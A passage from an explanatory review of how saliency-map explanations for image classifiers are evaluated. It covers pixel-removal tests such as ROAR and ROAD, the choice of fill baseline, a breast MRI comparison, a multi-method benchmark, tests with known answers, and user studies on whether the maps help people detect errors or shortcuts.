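The shape of the removed area can reveal the class. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of images labelled by whether an object is on the left or the right. If a good map marks the object and the tester blanks it out, the images can still be classified from the position of the blank area. The retrained network's accuracy stays high, so the test gives the good map a poor score.

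They measured this leak on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. For some methods, a network given only the black-and-white masks, with no pixel values, still classified almost 80% of images correctly. With the full photographs, the figure was about 85%.

ROAD (remove and debias) makes the holes harder to detect by replacing each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours. The four direct neighbours have a weight of 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones 1/12 each. Some neighbours may be missing too, so ROAD solves one system of equations for all the missing pixels in the image. It then adds a little random noise to stop the network from recognising the pattern left by the averaging.

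ROAD's fill made the test more consistent. A method that ranks pixels well should score well whether the tester removes the most or the least important pixels first. With a constant fill colour and retraining, the rankings of eight methods under these two orders had a correlation of −0.01. With ROAD's fill, the correlation rose to 0.61. Retraining also became nearly unnecessary, since the rankings of the methods with and without it had correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two orders. Without retraining, testing one method took 33 seconds instead of 65 minutes.

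Rong and colleagues tested only integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and variants of them, all of which produce fine-grained maps. Grad-CAM usually highlights one solid area. Replacing that area by averaging inward from its edges would leave a smooth smear, and in a large photograph a network may still be able to detect from the smear where pixels were removed.

Solid areas also have an advantage in removal tests. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed half of each bird photograph in a collection, either as scattered random pixels or as one random rectangle. Retrained networks reached 71% accuracy with the scattered pixels missing and 28% with the rectangle missing. Neither choice used information about a network, but a rectangle can remove a whole bird, while scattered gaps leave neighbouring pixels that show nearly the same thing.

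Song and colleagues then blurred the maps of real methods before running the tests. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the network, yet it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81. Blurring may have helped partly by removing noise, which makes the information already in a map easier to use, but that can't explain the random rectangle's result.

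The effect of blurring on Grad-CAM was inconclusive, perhaps because its maps are already smooth. This smoothness may help Grad-CAM in such tests. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that Grad-CAM slightly outperformed the paper's own method, which produces more detailed maps, in ROAR on CIFAR-10, and that smoothing those maps closed the gap.

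### The baseline and the home advantage of masking methods

Deletion and insertion need a baseline (a fill colour or blur), and *Back to the Baseline* (2025) finds that this choice heavily affects both the scores and the ranking of methods. It also finds that baselines that remove more information tend to produce more unfamiliar images.

Masking methods have an extra advantage in these tests because they also fill hidden pixels with a baseline. RISE ranks pixels by the class probability of partly hidden images, which is close to what deletion and insertion measure. If a network treats grey patches as evidence for "elephant", a map made with grey patches will reflect that quirk, and a test that uses grey patches will confirm it. Score-CAM has the same kind of advantage on average drop. A fairer test would use a different fill from the one used to make the map.

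Optimising a map for a faithfulness test removes much of the test's value. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* optimises maps for the area under the insertion and deletion curves. It guards against one problem by testing with two kinds of alteration, and it also measures the smallest alteration that changes the predicted class. A high score for an optimised map shows that the optimisation worked, but the optimisation may have found weaknesses in how the network handles altered images as well as real evidence.

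### A breast MRI study and an 11-method benchmark

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (September 2026), Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen examined how the method of removing patches affects a comparison of saliency maps on medical scans. Their network, built on a vision transformer, classified breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They removed patches from 116 test scans in four ways. Three methods replaced each patch with very dark values, very bright values or the darkest value in the scan. The fourth, attention masking, stops the transformer from attending to the patch, so it needs no replacement values. The table shows deletion scores, where lower is better.

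| Method | Dark fill | Darkest value in scan | Bright fill | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With the dark fill, a random ranking did about as well as any method. The fill was far darker than anything in the real scans, so the network's confidence probably fell sharply no matter which patches it covered. Attention masking clearly separated the methods from the random ranking.

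Poolpol and colleagues conclude that rankings depend strongly on the replacement. This overstates their evidence, because Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout were the top two under every replacement, and the two methods' confidence intervals overlapped whenever their order changed. They have better evidence that a bad replacement can make the test unable to distinguish a good map from a random one. The network was only 57% accurate, which doesn't invalidate a test of faithfulness, but the results may not carry over to a stronger network.

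To test how much class information contributes, the study also averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes, using absolute gradients. This worsened Grad-CAM's deletion score under attention masking from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the random baseline of 0.512. Methods that ignore the class, such as attention rollout, are therefore at a disadvantage against class-specific methods. Poolpol and colleagues recommend comparing methods only within each group.

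*A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, by Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, is a broader benchmark that appeared at a 2026 workshop of CVPR, a computer vision conference. It compared 11 methods on ResNet-50, ViT-Base and CLIP, using ImageNet and ten collections of medical images. The study included only correct predictions and averaged each method's ranks over six scores. Overall, SmoothGrad came first on ResNet-50, Grad-CAM on ViT-Base and occlusion on CLIP. SmoothGrad came 11th on ViT-Base, which is consistent with the finding in Nishankar and colleagues' cross-architecture benchmark that a method's success on one type of network is weak evidence of its success on another.

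The individual scores are more informative than the averages. The table shows some ImageNet results for ResNet-50 from the supplement to *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*. Sensitivity is the most a map changes when the image changes slightly. Random-direction integrated gradients follows randomly chosen paths and serves as a lower bound.

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Sensitivity (lower is better) | Average rank over six scores |
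|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.630 | 0.165 | 0.575 | 4.50 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.564 | 0.083 | 0.773 | 4.83 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.368 | 0.056 | 0.223 | 3.83 |
| Occlusion | 0.248 | 0.073 | 0.000 | 5.33 |
| Random-direction integrated gradients | 0.149 | 0.082 | 0.374 | 9.00 |

Of the 11 methods, Grad-CAM had the best insertion score and the worst deletion score, worse even than the method that serves as a lower bound. A plausible reason is that removing scattered pixels damages the whole photograph at once, so a speckled map gets a good deletion score whether or not it marks the right places.

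Guided backpropagation has the best average rank, although its maps barely change when random numbers replace the network's upper layers, and none of the six scores measures this. Two of the six scores have identical values throughout these results, so the average counts one measurement twice. Grad-CAM's average rank on ImageNet with ResNet-50 is 4.50 in the supplement but 2.67 in the main paper. Occlusion's sensitivity of exactly zero is also hard to accept. Kowsar and colleagues attribute it to the method's lack of randomness, but a method without randomness can still give different maps for different images, and occlusion scored 0.467 on ViT-Base. These problems are reasons for some caution about their selection guide, which recommends a method for each network and type of image.

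### Tests with a known answer

Researchers can avoid much of this uncertainty by controlling in advance what the network can use, as with the network with a blocked lower region or the white square in the corner of every car photograph. In planted-cue tests, the tester first confirms that the network relies on the cue, usually by removing it and measuring the loss of accuracy, then checks whether the map marks it.

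Synthetic images allow the same kind of check without a shortcut. Domeniconi and colleagues drew filled or empty circles, squares and triangles on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. All six classes had the same mix of backgrounds, so the networks could not use the background to tell them apart, and the networks reached about 99% accuracy on new backgrounds. A correct map should therefore mark only the shape.

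Domeniconi and colleagues used these images to test the scores. They made maps with ten methods on four networks, measured how closely each map matched the true shape, and computed how well each score tracked that match. Average drop tracked it worst, and their own ARCC, which is ADCC with ROAD in place of average drop, tracked it best. That ranking may partly reflect the data, because many of the shapes are small and ARCC penalises large highlights. The network also may not use the full shape. It could tell a triangle from a circle by one corner, and a map that marked only that corner would then be faithful but match the full shape poorly.

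FunnyBirds, a collection of computer-generated birds, deals with this by making body parts removable. A tester can render the same bird without its beak, which leaves a complete picture with no grey patch, then compare the fall in the class score with the importance the map gives the beak. The benchmark's overall score also checks whether the map includes the parts the network needs and whether it changes correctly when the tester asks about another class. On these birds, ARCC and ROAD tracked the overall score about equally well, and average drop was again the worst.

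These tests show that a method can fail or succeed under controlled conditions. A cartoon bird with separate parts is an easier case than a photograph of a lung, where the evidence may be a faint texture with no clear edge.

### Do the maps help people?

A faithful map can still be useless to the person looking at it. In the original Grad-CAM studies, people named the object that a map highlighted or judged which network seemed more reliable. Later studies used harder tasks and usually compared people who saw maps with people who didn't.

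*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022) tested with 1,150 participants whether saliency maps help people predict a classifier's answers. Participants studied example images and the classifier's answers, with or without maps, and then predicted its answers for new images without maps. The maps helped with a classifier that separated huskies from wolves by the background. Maps from some methods also helped with a classifier of leaves, whose distinguishing features most people don't know. No method helped with the third task, which was to understand a classifier's mistakes on two kinds of fox.

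*Sparks of Explainability* (2025), a thesis that summarises this work, reports that the maps were about as faithful and as simple in the tasks where they failed as in those where they helped, so better faithfulness scores would not have predicted success. The thesis suggests that the maps show people where to look but not what to look for. Consistent with this, the maps stopped helping when the regions they highlighted looked alike in both classes. If the map marks the muzzle on both foxes, for example, a person still has to work out which property of the muzzle matters.

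In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi and colleagues (2020) found similarly mixed results. Participants learned from the maps which features a network responded to, but became only slightly better at predicting its output for new images.

Spotting errors is harder still. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2022) showed people Grad-CAM maps for four possible classes of a photograph and asked them to pick the right class. They did well when the network had classified the photograph correctly, but little better than guessing when it was wrong. *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?* (Shen and Huang, 2020) asked people to guess which wrong label a network had given an image. Showing them maps lowered their accuracy by roughly ten percentage points.

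In *The Effectiveness of Feature Attribution Methods and Its Correlation with Automatic Evaluation Scores* (2021), Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen showed 320 lay users and 11 experts images with the network's labels and asked whether each label was right. Maps were no more effective than showing similar training images. People with maps did worse than the network alone at distinguishing dog breeds. The usual automatic scores for maps also correlated poorly with how well people and the network performed together.

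People may also largely ignore the maps once they have the network's answer. Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, asked people to estimate ages from photographs of faces. Seeing the network's estimate improved their accuracy, but adding a saliency map did not significantly change accuracy or trust, even when the map was random.

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested whether the maps can be used to detect errors without a person reading them. They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer at one hospital and tested 303,768 decisions per network there and at two other sites. For each decision, they measured how strongly the map concentrated on the relevant part of the chest. Adding this measure to an error detector that already used the network's confidence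 raised the area under the detector's performance curve by at most 0.011. For the convolutional network, concentration on the relevant part was associated with correct answers at one hospital and with wrong answers at another. They recommend monitoring confidence instead. A radiologist could notice things in a map that this single number misses, but the result gives little reason to expect a large benefit.

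Some recent studies still collect people's opinions of the maps. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether gradient maps gave enough information to understand a decision and whether they trusted the classification. Such ratings can show which maps people prefer, but not whether their trust is deserved, since a clean map may raise trust in a wrong answer as easily as in a right one.

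### Finding a shortcut nobody suspects

The strongest argument for saliency maps is that they can expose a classifier that is right for the wrong reason. The husky and wolf experiments support this, including the earlier one by Ribeiro and colleagues, in which nearly all the students mentioned snow after seeing the explanations. But snow is easy to see and name, and it occupies its own part of the picture. The people in these studies were also judging a classifier's general behavior from several examples, which is easier than explaining a single mistake.

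In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations, including saliency maps, would reveal a shortcut to someone who didn't know what it was. They planted a small tag, a stripe or a slight blur in the training images of one class and confirmed that the resulting networks relied on it. The explanations were ineffective at revealing these shortcuts, especially the blur, because it covers the whole image and a heatmap has no particular place to highlight. Some maps also appeared to show reliance on a cue that the network did not use.

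An earlier study by the same group, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), is more encouraging about the maps themselves, which revealed a network's reliance on a planted background. But participants made little use of the maps when judging whether a classifier was defective, and relied mainly on whether its predicted labels looked right. A classifier that uses a shortcut usually labels familiar images correctly, so people who judge it by its labels are likely to miss a defect that the maps might have revealed.
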